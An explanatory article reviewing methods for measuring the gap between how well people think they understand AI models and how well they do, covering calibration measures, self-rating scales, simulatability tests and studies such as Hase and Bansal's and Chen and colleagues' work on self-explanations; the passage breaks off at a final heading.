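# Measuring the Gap Between How Well People Think They Understand an AI Model and How Well They Do

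## What is the gap between feeling and having understanding of an AI model?

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application or a question, into an output, such as a risk estimate or an answer. Most modern models go through so many internal steps that a person cannot follow how an input led to an output. People who use or study a model can therefore misjudge how well they understand it. Psychologists and researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds tools for making models understandable, have developed several ways to measure this error.

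In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) let 107 online workers explore a model that estimates the risk of default on loans. An explanation display used coloured shading to mark which facts about an applicant had pushed the risk estimate up or down. Afterwards the workers rated their understanding at 4.75 on average on a 7-point scale, where 4 stood for grasping the relative importance of the individual facts. On eight questions about what the model would predict, they averaged 2.66 correct answers, compared with 1.86 expected from blind guessing.

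The gap is the mismatch between self-rated and tested understanding. Self-rated understanding is how well a person says they understand a model. Tested understanding is how well they answer questions about the model that have checkable answers, such as what it will output for a given applicant. Measuring the gap requires both, because a high or low rating can be accurate, depending on how well the person predicts the model.

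A reading experiment shows why measuring the gap takes both a rating and a test. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, asked 94 students to search short texts for contradictions and then to rate, from 1 to 4, how well they had understood each text. In the hardest version, the contradiction came at the end of three paragraphs, in wording that presented it as new information. Of the 47 students who read that version, 40 rated their understanding at 3 or 4, and 29 missed the contradiction. Glenberg and colleagues counted only the 24 who did both as having an illusion of knowing. The ratings alone would not have separated these students from the 16 confident readers who found the contradiction, and the test alone would not have separated them from the five who missed it but rated their understanding low.

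Measuring both perceived and actual understanding matters as much with AI. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results from participants who were asked how well they understood and were then tested. Judging by their test scores, people shown Shapley explanations, which divide a prediction among the input facts as in the loan case, overestimated how well they could generalise from what they had seen. They also seem to have believed, wrongly, that the display told them how to change the model's decision. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that the display worked.

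### Three things a person can misjudge

The gap between feeling and having understanding often refers to different errors. People working with AI can misjudge how well they understand the model, how well they understand a topic it has explained, or how well they scored on a task done with its help. To test understanding of the model, a researcher can ask a person something like what it will predict for a particular applicant. To test understanding of a topic, the researcher has to ask the person to explain it or answer questions about it. For a score, the researcher only needs to compare the person's estimate with the number of correct answers.

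*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, compared how well 102 university students thought they could explain topics with how well they did. One group put four questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which gave answers that the researchers controlled in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and a control group received only the questions. All the students then predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations and rated them. The difference between the prediction and the later rating was largest in the chatbot group, whose explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who received the texts directly.

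Since the texts were the same, the likely cause is how the students obtained them, although 102 students in three groups is a small sample. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* offers a possible explanation, which is that people may feel they already know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Either way, the students misjudged how well they understood the four topics. Someone can overrate or underrate what they learned about tides from a chatbot and have no view at all about how the chatbot works.

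*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 559 people solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with access to an AI assistant. One group saw only the assistant's answer. Another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace, the long step-by-step text that some models write before they answer. Afterwards, all three groups estimated that they had solved about eight problems correctly. The answer-only group had solved 6.2 on average, the summary group 6.1 and the full-trace group 5.5.

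The finding that every group overestimated is solid, though the size of the overestimate may partly reflect the choice of problems. Fernandes and colleagues deliberately kept some problems that the models got wrong, and the models alone scored five out of ten. A participant who expected the assistant to be as reliable as usual would therefore have guessed too high. The difference between the groups is harder to interpret because the full-trace group used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two used GPT-5. The two models performed equally well on the chosen problems, but their text may not have been equally helpful.

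*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of work on AI and self-assessment, offers an explanation for such errors. Without tools, a novice's essay usually reads like a novice's, so people can judge their competence from what they produce. With AI, a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's, and Koch suggests that people then raise their opinion of themselves to match. Koch presents this as a working model and notes that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks, mostly LSAT-style reasoning, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers.

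None of this measures how well people understand the AI. Fernandes and colleagues did not ask participants to predict the assistant's answers, so a participant who guessed eight and scored six may have had a good grasp of the assistant's weaknesses or none. The four methods below measure misjudgement of the model itself.

### Where the methods come from

Most of the methods for measuring this gap are older than the AI models researchers now apply them to. They began in research on metacomprehension, which is how people judge their own comprehension, in this case of texts they had read.

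Maki and Berry (1984), in *Metacomprehension of text material*, had students read sections of text, predict how they would do on multiple-choice questions, and then take the test. Students who scored above the median predicted better results for the sections whose questions they later answered correctly, but students below the median did not. When the test came immediately after reading, both groups predicted their results on the first test with some accuracy but failed to predict their results on the second.

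Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein ran a similar study in 1985, which they describe in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987). Their subjects read 15 short texts, rated their confidence that they could use a principle from each text to judge an inference, and then judged whether an inference was valid. They report that the correlation between confidence and success did not differ significantly from zero in any of the three experiments. Glenberg and Epstein also see a weak correlation in Maki and Berry's results, describing it as low but above zero for the first half of the chapter, where Maki and Berry call the predictions accurate.

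Even a single true-or-false question per text could reveal a relation between confidence and performance. When Glenberg and Epstein also asked people how confident they were in the answer they had just given, those ratings tracked success, quite strongly in the 1987 experiment. In the 1985 study, people who had already answered one question about a text could also predict, better than chance, how they would do on another. Glenberg and Epstein proposed that the experience of answering, such as how easily the relevant statements came to mind, gives people a cue that reading alone does not.

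In the 1987 experiment, students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read texts in both subjects. The more expert they were in a subject, the less well their confidence tracked which of its texts they would get right. Across the two subjects together, however, their confidence tracked their results well. Glenberg and Epstein concluded that the students based their ratings on how they saw themselves ("I know physics") and hardly considered how well they had followed the particular text. Programmers could be rating their understanding of a particular AI model in the same way, though the experiment involved only texts.

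The other line of research started with everyday devices. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how 48 items work, including zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

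The two lines of research measure the error differently. Metacomprehension researchers compare a person's confidence with a test score. Rozenblit and Keil compare a person's first rating with a later one, assuming that people rate themselves more accurately after trying to explain. With an AI model, researchers can also test whether people correctly predict its next output, which a zipper does not allow in the same form. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) judged that asking people to predict an AI's decisions is a promising way to study how they picture the system, especially when combined with interviews.

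### Two senses of "calibration"

Both literatures use "calibration" for the match between confidence and performance, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the more familiar sense, given by Koch, a person is perfectly calibrated if, for example, they are right about 70% of the time across all the judgements in which they report 70% confidence. This is a matter of having the right overall level of confidence. Glenberg and Epstein use the word for the degree of association between confidence and performance, so a person is well calibrated if they are more confident about the texts they have understood than about the texts they have not. *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy* calls this ability to tell well-understood topics from poorly understood ones relative metacomprehension accuracy.

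A person's average confidence can match their success rate without showing which of their predictions are wrong, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Anna and Ben each predict a model's decision in ten loan cases, and each gets six right. Anna reports 60% confidence every time, so her average is exactly right, but her confidence is the same for correct and incorrect predictions. Ben reports 90% on the six he gets right and 80% on the four he gets wrong. His average of 86% is far above his success rate, but anyone who knew his habits could identify his errors from his confidence. Ben could therefore check only the cases where he feels slightly less sure, while Anna would do well to check all of hers.

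Fernandes and colleagues measured felt and actual understanding in the same people, who rated their confidence after each of the ten logic problems. Average confidence exceeded the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points in the answer-only group, 22 in the summary group and nearly 27 in the full-trace group. Participants had a weak but real ability to tell when they were right, as their confidence was 5 to 7 points higher on a 100-point scale for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

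The full-trace group was more overconfident, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this separation, which they call "metacognitive sensitivity", was relatively weaker with full traces. Their results support this less well than they support greater overconfidence. The other measure on which the full-trace group did worse, the Brier score (the average squared distance between confidence and the actual result), depends on both overconfidence and metacognitive sensitivity, so overconfidence alone can make it worse.

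The two senses of calibration are easier to keep apart under separate names, bias and relative accuracy. A bias score measures whether the overall level of confidence is right, and a positive value means overestimation. Relative accuracy measures whether confidence is higher where the person is correct, and researchers usually express it as gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. The two other methods, re-rating and prediction tests, do not correspond directly to either sense. Re-rating involves no score. A prediction test measures simulatability, the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's outputs. The test captures only tested understanding, so it reveals a gap only when the researcher also collects a rating to compare with it.

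| Method | What it compares | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Bias score | Average confidence on a set of questions about the model | Average performance on the same questions, on the same scale |
| Relative accuracy (usually gamma) | Confidence on the questions a person gets right | Confidence on the questions the same person gets wrong |
| Re-rating | Self-rated understanding before trying to explain the model | Self-rated understanding after trying |
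| Prediction test | The outputs a person expects from the model | The outputs the model actually gives |

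## What are people asked when they rate their own understanding?

Researchers mainly ask people for four types of self-rating: their overall understanding of the model, their understanding of each feature or topic, their confidence in each prediction, and an estimate of their own test score. A feature is a fact the model takes as input, such as a loan applicant's income. The type of rating limits which measures of the gap researchers can compute.

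An overall rating often consists of one sentence and a scale. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, 2019) asked people to rate the statement "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (*Better Together?*, 2024) had people complete the sentence "I think that I understand the system..." with one of five answers from "very little" to "very well". Re-rating only requires asking a question like this twice. If people also take a test, researchers can use overall ratings to check whether those who rate themselves higher get better scores. Researchers can't calculate a gamma from one overall rating, because gamma compares several ratings from the same person. To calculate a bias score, they must first convert the rating to the test's scale.

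Researchers can ask people to rate their understanding of one feature or topic at a time, which gives several ratings per person. Rozenblit and Keil did this with devices, and Glenberg and Epstein with texts. For a loan model, a researcher might ask how well someone understands what the model does with credit history, then ask the same about income. If each rating has its own test questions, the researcher can compute gamma. Cheng and colleagues asked some suitable test questions, such as how raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would change an applicant's chances. They hid the attribute's name so that people could not rely on their existing beliefs about admissions. But they collected only the overall rating of understanding, so we cannot tell from their data whether people knew which attributes they had misunderstood.

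Each confidence rating applies to a single output. Chromik and colleagues described a loan request, asked participants "What do you think will the ML [machine learning] predict?", and gave them five ranges of risk to choose from. After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 ("very unconfident") to 5 ("very confident"). Each person gave eight answers with ratings, which is enough to compute a rough gamma. A bias score is easier to compute from percentages, because "very confident" does not correspond to any particular success rate.

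Fernandes and colleagues asked people to estimate their own scores. Such an estimate is on the same scale as the actual score, so researchers can compare the two directly. But each person gives only one number, so the estimate doesn't show which answers they doubted. People who estimate before a test have to guess how hard the questions will be as well as how much they know. After the test, they can draw on how the answering went, which was the better guide in Glenberg and Epstein's experiments.

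### Scales that describe each level

When people rate a statement like "I understand the admission algorithm," they have to decide for themselves what counts as understanding. One person may choose 6 because they know which facts the model considers, while another may choose 3 because they cannot work out its decisions exactly. An anchored scale reduces this problem by describing what particular levels mean.

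Chromik and colleagues adapted the seven-point scale from Rozenblit and Keil's experiments to AI models. They demonstrated the scale before the study began and described three of its levels. People at level 1 think they can name the features the model has access to and what it predicts. At level 4, they think they understand the relative importance of the features, for example that credit history matters more than education. At level 7, they think they know how much each value of a feature contributes and how features interact, meaning how the effect of one depends on the value of another. In one of the loan requests, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Someone at level 7 would think they know roughly how large that effect is and when it changes.

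The descriptions make a rating easier to check, since a researcher can test someone who chooses level 4 by asking them to rank the features. Chromik and colleagues instead asked six questions about the range of risk that the model would predict and two about which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. A person could know the features' order of importance, as level 4 requires, and still put a request in the wrong 20-point range. Part of the gap between participants' ratings and scores may therefore come from a test that required more understanding than they had claimed. The descriptions also leave levels 2, 3, 5 and 6 undefined, and the participants' average rating falls between two described levels.

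### Questions about the explanation

Many questionnaires ask what people think of an explanation display but measure little of what they know. Robert Hoffman, a co-author of the DARPA review, and his colleagues worked on a set of questions about satisfaction with explanations. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), they assessed nine questions with a content validity ratio, which is based on how many judges consider a question essential to what the questionnaire is meant to measure. The ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), where n of N judges call the question essential, so it is 0.6 if eight of ten do. A high ratio means that judges think a question belongs in a satisfaction questionnaire, not that it measures understanding.

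Researchers also use "satisfaction" for several different things. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, lists studies of satisfaction with types of visualisation, styles of explanation and the information provided. A person can be satisfied with a chart and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

Questions that researchers classify as being about understanding may concern something else. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists several questions in this category. People who answer "Was the AI system misleading or clear?" are judging the system. A clinician who agrees with the statement "The system provided useful information to understand patient's performance for assessment" is reporting that the system helped them understand the patient, and may know nothing about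 how the system reached its assessment.

Reviews suggest that self-report is very common. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites a review by Van der Waa and colleagues, who found that many articles on explanation methods included no evaluation with users and that many relied heavily on subjective measures of satisfaction, trust and confidence. It also cites Lopes and colleagues, who found that a large portion of the literature uses questionnaires and interviews to evaluate satisfaction. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* sorts measures into six categories, five of which rely mainly on self-report. The sixth covers what people do with explanations, such as how long they spend on them. This is more objective than a questionnaire, but measuring how long people spend reading an explanation also does not test whether they understand it.

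A study can reach the wrong conclusion if it relies on such questionnaires alone. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compares actionable explanations, which people can use in the task, with placebic ones, which have only the form of an explanation, and with no explanation. People given actionable explanations performed significantly better than those given placebic ones, but their advantage over people given no explanation was not statistically significant. Answers to the final survey did not differ significantly between the groups, so researchers who had only the survey might have concluded that all three conditions were equally good.

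### When the reference point moves

Ratings can be hard to interpret even when the question is clearly about the person's own understanding, because people judge how much they know against how much they think there is to know. Someone who learns more about a model may discover that it is more complicated than they assumed, so their rating can stay the same or fall even though their understanding has improved.

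Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment with 199 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers studied an algorithm that used fifteen attributes to sort applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four groups saw applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions, in displays that differed in two ways. "White-box" displays included a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, while "black-box" displays did not. Interactive displays let people change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed, while static ones only let them browse fixed profiles. Everyone then answered twelve questions about the algorithm and rated their understanding. The averages below are derived from the published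 regression results.

| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Control (list of attributes) | 4.63 | 4.70 |
| Static, black-box | 5.18 | 4.98 |
| Static, white-box | 5.97 | 5.00 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.94 | 5.34 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.50 | 5.39 |

Interactive displays raised both scores and ratings, while showing the algorithm's workings raised scores but hardly affected ratings. Among people with static displays, those who saw the bar chart got 0.79 more questions right and rated themselves only 0.02 points higher. With interactive displays, the differences were 0.56 questions and 0.05 rating points.

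Cheng and colleagues report a larger white-box advantage of 1.09 questions, which was statistically significant, and a rating difference of 0.18, which was not. Judging by their group figures, their regression seems to have compared the static white-box group with the static black-box and control groups combined. That would make the advantage look larger and more certain than it would in a comparison of white-box with black-box displays alone.

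They offer two possible reasons why the ratings did not rise with the scores. The bar chart may have made the algorithm look more complex, leading people to underestimate their understanding, or the extra mental effort may have lowered their confidence. The experiment tested neither explanation. The ratings also seem to have reflected how people saw themselves, as they did for Glenberg and Epstein's students. Participants who reported more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not score higher. Those with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right, but their ratings were no higher.

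Schmude and colleagues interviewed 43 people without expertise in AI, 12 individually and 31 in eight groups, about how they rated their understanding of an algorithm designed to predict job-seekers' chances of employment for the Austrian employment agency. Participants read a mock newspaper article about the system and rated their understanding. They then explored a set of 36 short explanations on paper, used them to answer four questions about a fictional job-seeker, and rated their understanding again.

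After reading only the newspaper article, 29 of the 43 participants said they understood the system "well" or "very well". After working with the explanations, 12 raised their rating, 11 lowered it and 20 left it unchanged. Schmude and colleagues describe the unchanged ratings as a majority, but in their table they are slightly less than half. In the interviews, however, participants said that their understanding had improved. One who had rated their understanding as "good" both times said it was "much more informed now". Another, whose rating was also unchanged, said they did not yet understand the system fully but that "it's definitely better than before".

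Schmude and colleagues call this process "calibrating understanding", which differs from both senses of calibration in research on confidence. They suggest that participants first judged themselves against the article. The explanations then showed them gaps in their knowledge, and they filled some of these but realised that they could not read everything. In the second rating, they judged themselves against this larger body of information. Two people who lowered their rating had answered all four questions about Harald correctly.

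The participants' comments are good evidence that some people changed their standard, but it is less clear how much of the change in ratings this explains. Most people who lowered their rating had started at 4 or 5 on the five-point scale, and most who raised it had started at 3 or below. Ratings that vary by chance would show the same pattern, because extreme ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones. Some people who lowered their rating may also have overrated themselves after reading the article and then corrected the mistake. The four questions cannot settle this, because participants answered them only once and could look up the answers in the explanations.

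Evidence that more information lowers ratings is also weaker than Schmude and colleagues suggest. They cite Cheng and colleagues for the finding that white-box explanations reduced self-rated understanding, but in that experiment the explanations only failed to raise it. They also mention a 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people who saw no explanation rated their understanding higher than people who saw faithful explanations did. That is closer to the predicted fall, though it compares different groups.

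Later work shows that ratings can also rise when people receive more information. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studied AI-generated explanations of charts about models. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding at 3.96 on average with the explanations and 3.61 without them. This rise may reflect better understanding, or the charts may simply have seemed easier to read. Average ratings also ranged from 3.32 to 4.26 across scenarios, so they depended on the chart as well as on the explanations.

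*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of an explanation matters too. The study showed 200 people graphs with highlighted sections that supposedly indicated what a simulated AI had based its decisions on. The accuracy of the highlighting varied, and people's ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI's decisions only when it was completely accurate. The analysis was exploratory, but the result is a concern for studies that use real explanation methods, because the people giving the ratings usually cannot tell how accurate an explanation is.

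Schmude and colleagues propose asking a second question alongside the rating: "How much information do you feel you currently have about the presented AI system?" People would answer on a five-point scale from "very little" to "very much". If someone's rating stays the same while their answer to this question rises, a researcher has reason to think the person's standard has changed. However, someone could answer "much" without knowing how much more information there is. Asking how much there is to know about the system would measure the reference point more directly, and asking this before and after the explanation would show whether the reference point had moved.

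## How is a person's ability to predict a model tested?

Researchers often compare people's ratings of their own understanding with their scores on a prediction test. The test measures simulatability, or how well people can predict what the model will do. A badly designed test can make scores far too high. In much recent work, the score is more a measure of the explanation display than of the people who read it.

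### What simulatability means

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses a strict definition of "simulatable", under which a person must be able to take in the whole model at once. Given the input and the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training, the person should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.

By this standard, the size of a model matters more than its type. A very deep decision tree or a very long list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a branching series of questions, may be too large to take in as a whole, even though any single case passes through only a few of the questions. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the amount of calculation per prediction.

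Most modern models fail Lipton's test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed experiments that work with models of any size, because people only have to predict the output correctly, by any method. For example, someone might notice that a loan model rejects nearly everyone with a short credit history and predict its decisions well without knowing any of its calculations. It is therefore unclear how much a correct prediction shows about a person's understanding of the model.

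### Forward, counterfactual and relative simulation

In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. For example, a researcher might show people a sentence from a film review and ask whether the model will classify it as positive or negative. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. Researchers have to make this clear because people tend to give the answer they believe is true. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) described the model to participants as a robot and told them to predict the robot's answer and set aside their own opinions.

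When a model's output is a number, people can't be expected to predict it exactly. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a study that scored the distance between a person's estimate and the model's output. The paper's own survey instead asked people to choose from several answers. Chromik and colleagues similarly asked people to choose among five ranges of risk.

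In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's output, then predict the model's output after the input is changed. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which a model had classified as positive. They then asked how the model would classify "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The model still classified it as positive. Cheng and colleagues' question about raising an unnamed attribute from 40 to 70 was also a counterfactual simulation question.

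Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described counterfactual simulation as asking people what they would have to change to get a particular output, such as which fact about a rejected applicant would have to be different for the model to approve the loan. Hase and Bansal asked for predictions instead, because it is easier to collect many predictions than to have people invent changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the prediction version, but *Rules or Weights?* (2026) has people edit the input and counts an edit as successful if it changes the model's prediction. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because finding a change that works is a different task from judging the effect of a given change.

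In relative simulation, people choose which of several cases the model scores highest. Chromik and colleagues, for example, asked which of three loan requests had the highest or lowest predicted risk. People can answer such items if they know how the model ranks cases, even if they are wrong about the scores themselves. Someone who thinks every estimate is 20 percentage points higher than it is would fail many forward items but could still get every relative item right. Relative items are therefore a fairer test of people who claim only to know which features matter most.

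In a related test, people see an input with the model's real output and several fake ones, and try to pick out the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this as a form of forward simulation. The test is useful for long text outputs, which nobody could predict word for word.

### Baselines, test items and chance

People can often predict a model's output without any help from an explanation. They may know the correct answer and assume that the model does too, or they may have seen enough of its past decisions to spot a pattern. To find out what an explanation adds, a researcher has to measure how well people do without it:

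gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted about 71% of a model's outputs on census data before seeing any explanations. If their accuracy were 72% after they saw explanations, the gain would be one percentage point, but a researcher who tested people only afterwards might conclude that the explanations worked well. Accuracy can also fall if an explanation misleads people.

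The test items must also differ from the ones explained, because many explanations include the model's output or make it obvious. If a display shows that the model estimated an applicant's risk at 62%, asking people to predict that estimate only tests whether they can read the display. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for the explanations and the test. In their own forward test, people studied explanations of some cases and made predictions about others.

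The problem persists, partly because Doshi-Velez and Kim define forward simulation as predicting a model's output for an input while seeing an explanation for that same input. *Rules or Weights?* defines it the same way. The test is still informative if the explanation leaves people some work to do, such as adding up a list of weights. It then measures how well they can use an explanation, but this skill may not help them predict the model's output when they don't have one.

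Scores also depend on how many answers people can choose from. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested people's understanding of a system that makes recommendations to groups. People did best at judging whether an output was correct, but that task had only two possible answers, while the other two had at least four. Someone guessing would get half of the two-option questions right and at most a quarter of the others.

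A researcher can correct for this by calculating how far people got from chance towards a perfect score:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this formula, 70% on two-option questions and 55% on four-option questions both come to 0.4. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight, where blind guessing would give 1.86, so they got only about 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

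Even the corrected score can be misleading if people can do well by following a simple rule. Hase and Bansal's models classified about 81% of film reviews and 83% of census records correctly, so on randomly chosen items, people who always gave the true answer would score about that well without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. In their counterfactual test, the model's output changed in half of the cases, so people could not do well by always repeating its first answer.

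### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal used these controls to test five kinds of explanation on two kinds of data. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

The LIME method approximated the model near a particular input with a simple weighted sum and showed people five words or facts with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very probably make the same prediction. The Decision Boundary method showed a series of small changes that would lead to a different prediction. The Prototype method showed the most similar example from a set that a model had learned to compare new cases with. A Composite display combined all four.

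The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them returned for a second test with different data and another method. The study collected 2,166 responses over 39 tests. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how changes to inputs would affect the model's output, first without explanations of its original predictions and then with them.

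The table shows gains in percentage points. The first two gain columns combine both types of test and the last two combine both types of data, so the two pairs of columns group the same responses differently.

| | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Gain with LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 (p = .014) | 5.7 | 5.3 |
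| Gain with Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Gain with Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 (p = .032) |
| Gain with Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Gain with Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on census data and Prototype's gain in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Combining four methods in the Composite display did not reliably help. Hase and Bansal concluded that many explanations may not noticeably help people predict a model, but warned that their estimates were imprecise. Most of the gains were uncertain by around ten points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement of five points.

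The two significant gains are also uncertain. If no explanation helped, twenty comparisons at the 5% level would still produce one false positive on average. In the forward test, the students saw the 16 examples twice, and nobody saw them twice without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from the second look rather than from the explanations.

An explanation can be accurate and still be of little help, as one of Hase and Bansal's examples shows. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When the researchers changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", the model's output became negative. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". From this, people could infer that the output would probably stay positive while that word was there, but not what would happen without it. After people had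 seen explanations, only 7 of the 13 responses to this item were correct.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" These ratings did not reliably predict whether they got the counterfactual item right. For the film reviews, an increase from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. For the census data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Any change in accuracy associated with a one-point difference in ratings would therefore have to be fairly small, though the study does not show that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

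When whole methods are compared, ratings only partly match gains in prediction accuracy. On census data, LIME had the highest average rating, 5.36, and the largest gain, but the Composite display came second with 5.10 and had almost no gain. As in many satisfaction questionnaires, the students rated the explanations and not their own understanding, so the ratings cannot show a gap between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they did.

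### When a language model explains itself

Language models can explain how they reached an answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's other answers. In one example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explains that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answers that it is not. The explanation is reasonable as a statement about Morocco, but it misleads readers about how GPT-4 will answer related questions.

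Chen and colleagues scored each explanation in two ways. They had language models write several related questions, and people then inferred from the explanation what the model would answer to each one. If the explanation implied no answer, the question counted as unsimulatable and they left it out. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which people's inference matched the model's answer:

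precision = matching inferences / simulatable questions

If a model's explanation leads to ten questions, six of them might be simulatable. If people correctly infer the model's answers to five of those six, precision is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Generality measures how varied the simulatable questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions

Chen and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. The simplest divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both questions, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one of three words, so their similarity is 0.33. If an explanation allowed readers to answer only these two questions, its generality would be 1 − 0.33, or 0.67. An explanation about what all humans eat would apply to more varied questions than one about what Muslims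 eat, so it would tend to have higher generality.

People often disagree about what an explanation implies. For example, a model might compare average lifespans to explain why monkeys do not outlive humans. Some of Chen and colleagues' annotators thought this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others thought it did not, because the explanation does not mention turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore told annotators to decide whether the explanation logically implies an answer, and to use common knowledge only to fill in what the explanation leaves out. For instance, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, since people know that pigs are omnivores.

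These rules reduce disagreement, but they also change what the test measures. Hase and Bansal's students could predict the model's output however they liked, using what they had learned from earlier examples, while Chen and colleagues' annotators worked out what a text implies. The annotators' answers show what a careful reader should expect from the model, which may differ from what people actually expect after reading the explanation in their own way.

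The experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. When the models had to choose which of two replies people would prefer, precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 made the predictions on this task instead of people. It made little difference whether a model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards. Chen and colleagues consider 80% low for questions with two possible answers.

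It is hard to tell how much of that 80% is due to the explanations. As Hong and Roth point out, Chen and colleagues only tested people who were given explanations, so there is no baseline accuracy without them. The closest comparison comes from a check in which the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does respond to what an explanation says. However, a false explanation misleads people, so 38% is probably lower than they would have scored with no explanation.

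Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. For each question, they calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision across four explanations, one from each combination of model and method. The average was close to zero, at 0.01 or 0.02 depending on the type of correlation. They concluded that training models to write explanations that people like may not produce explanations that help people predict the models.

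The near-zero correlation between plausibility and precision may be too low. People agreed only moderately about plausibility, with a correlation of about 0.38, though Chen and colleagues argue that this agreement is still far higher than the correlation with precision. Precision was also measured roughly, because each explanation had at most ten questions and the researchers discarded the unsimulatable ones. Random error in the precision scores would pull the correlation towards zero even if more plausible explanations were somewhat more precise. The result is still a reason not to use plausibility in place of a prediction test, and it agrees with what Hase and Bansal found about ratings.

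### Predicting longer text

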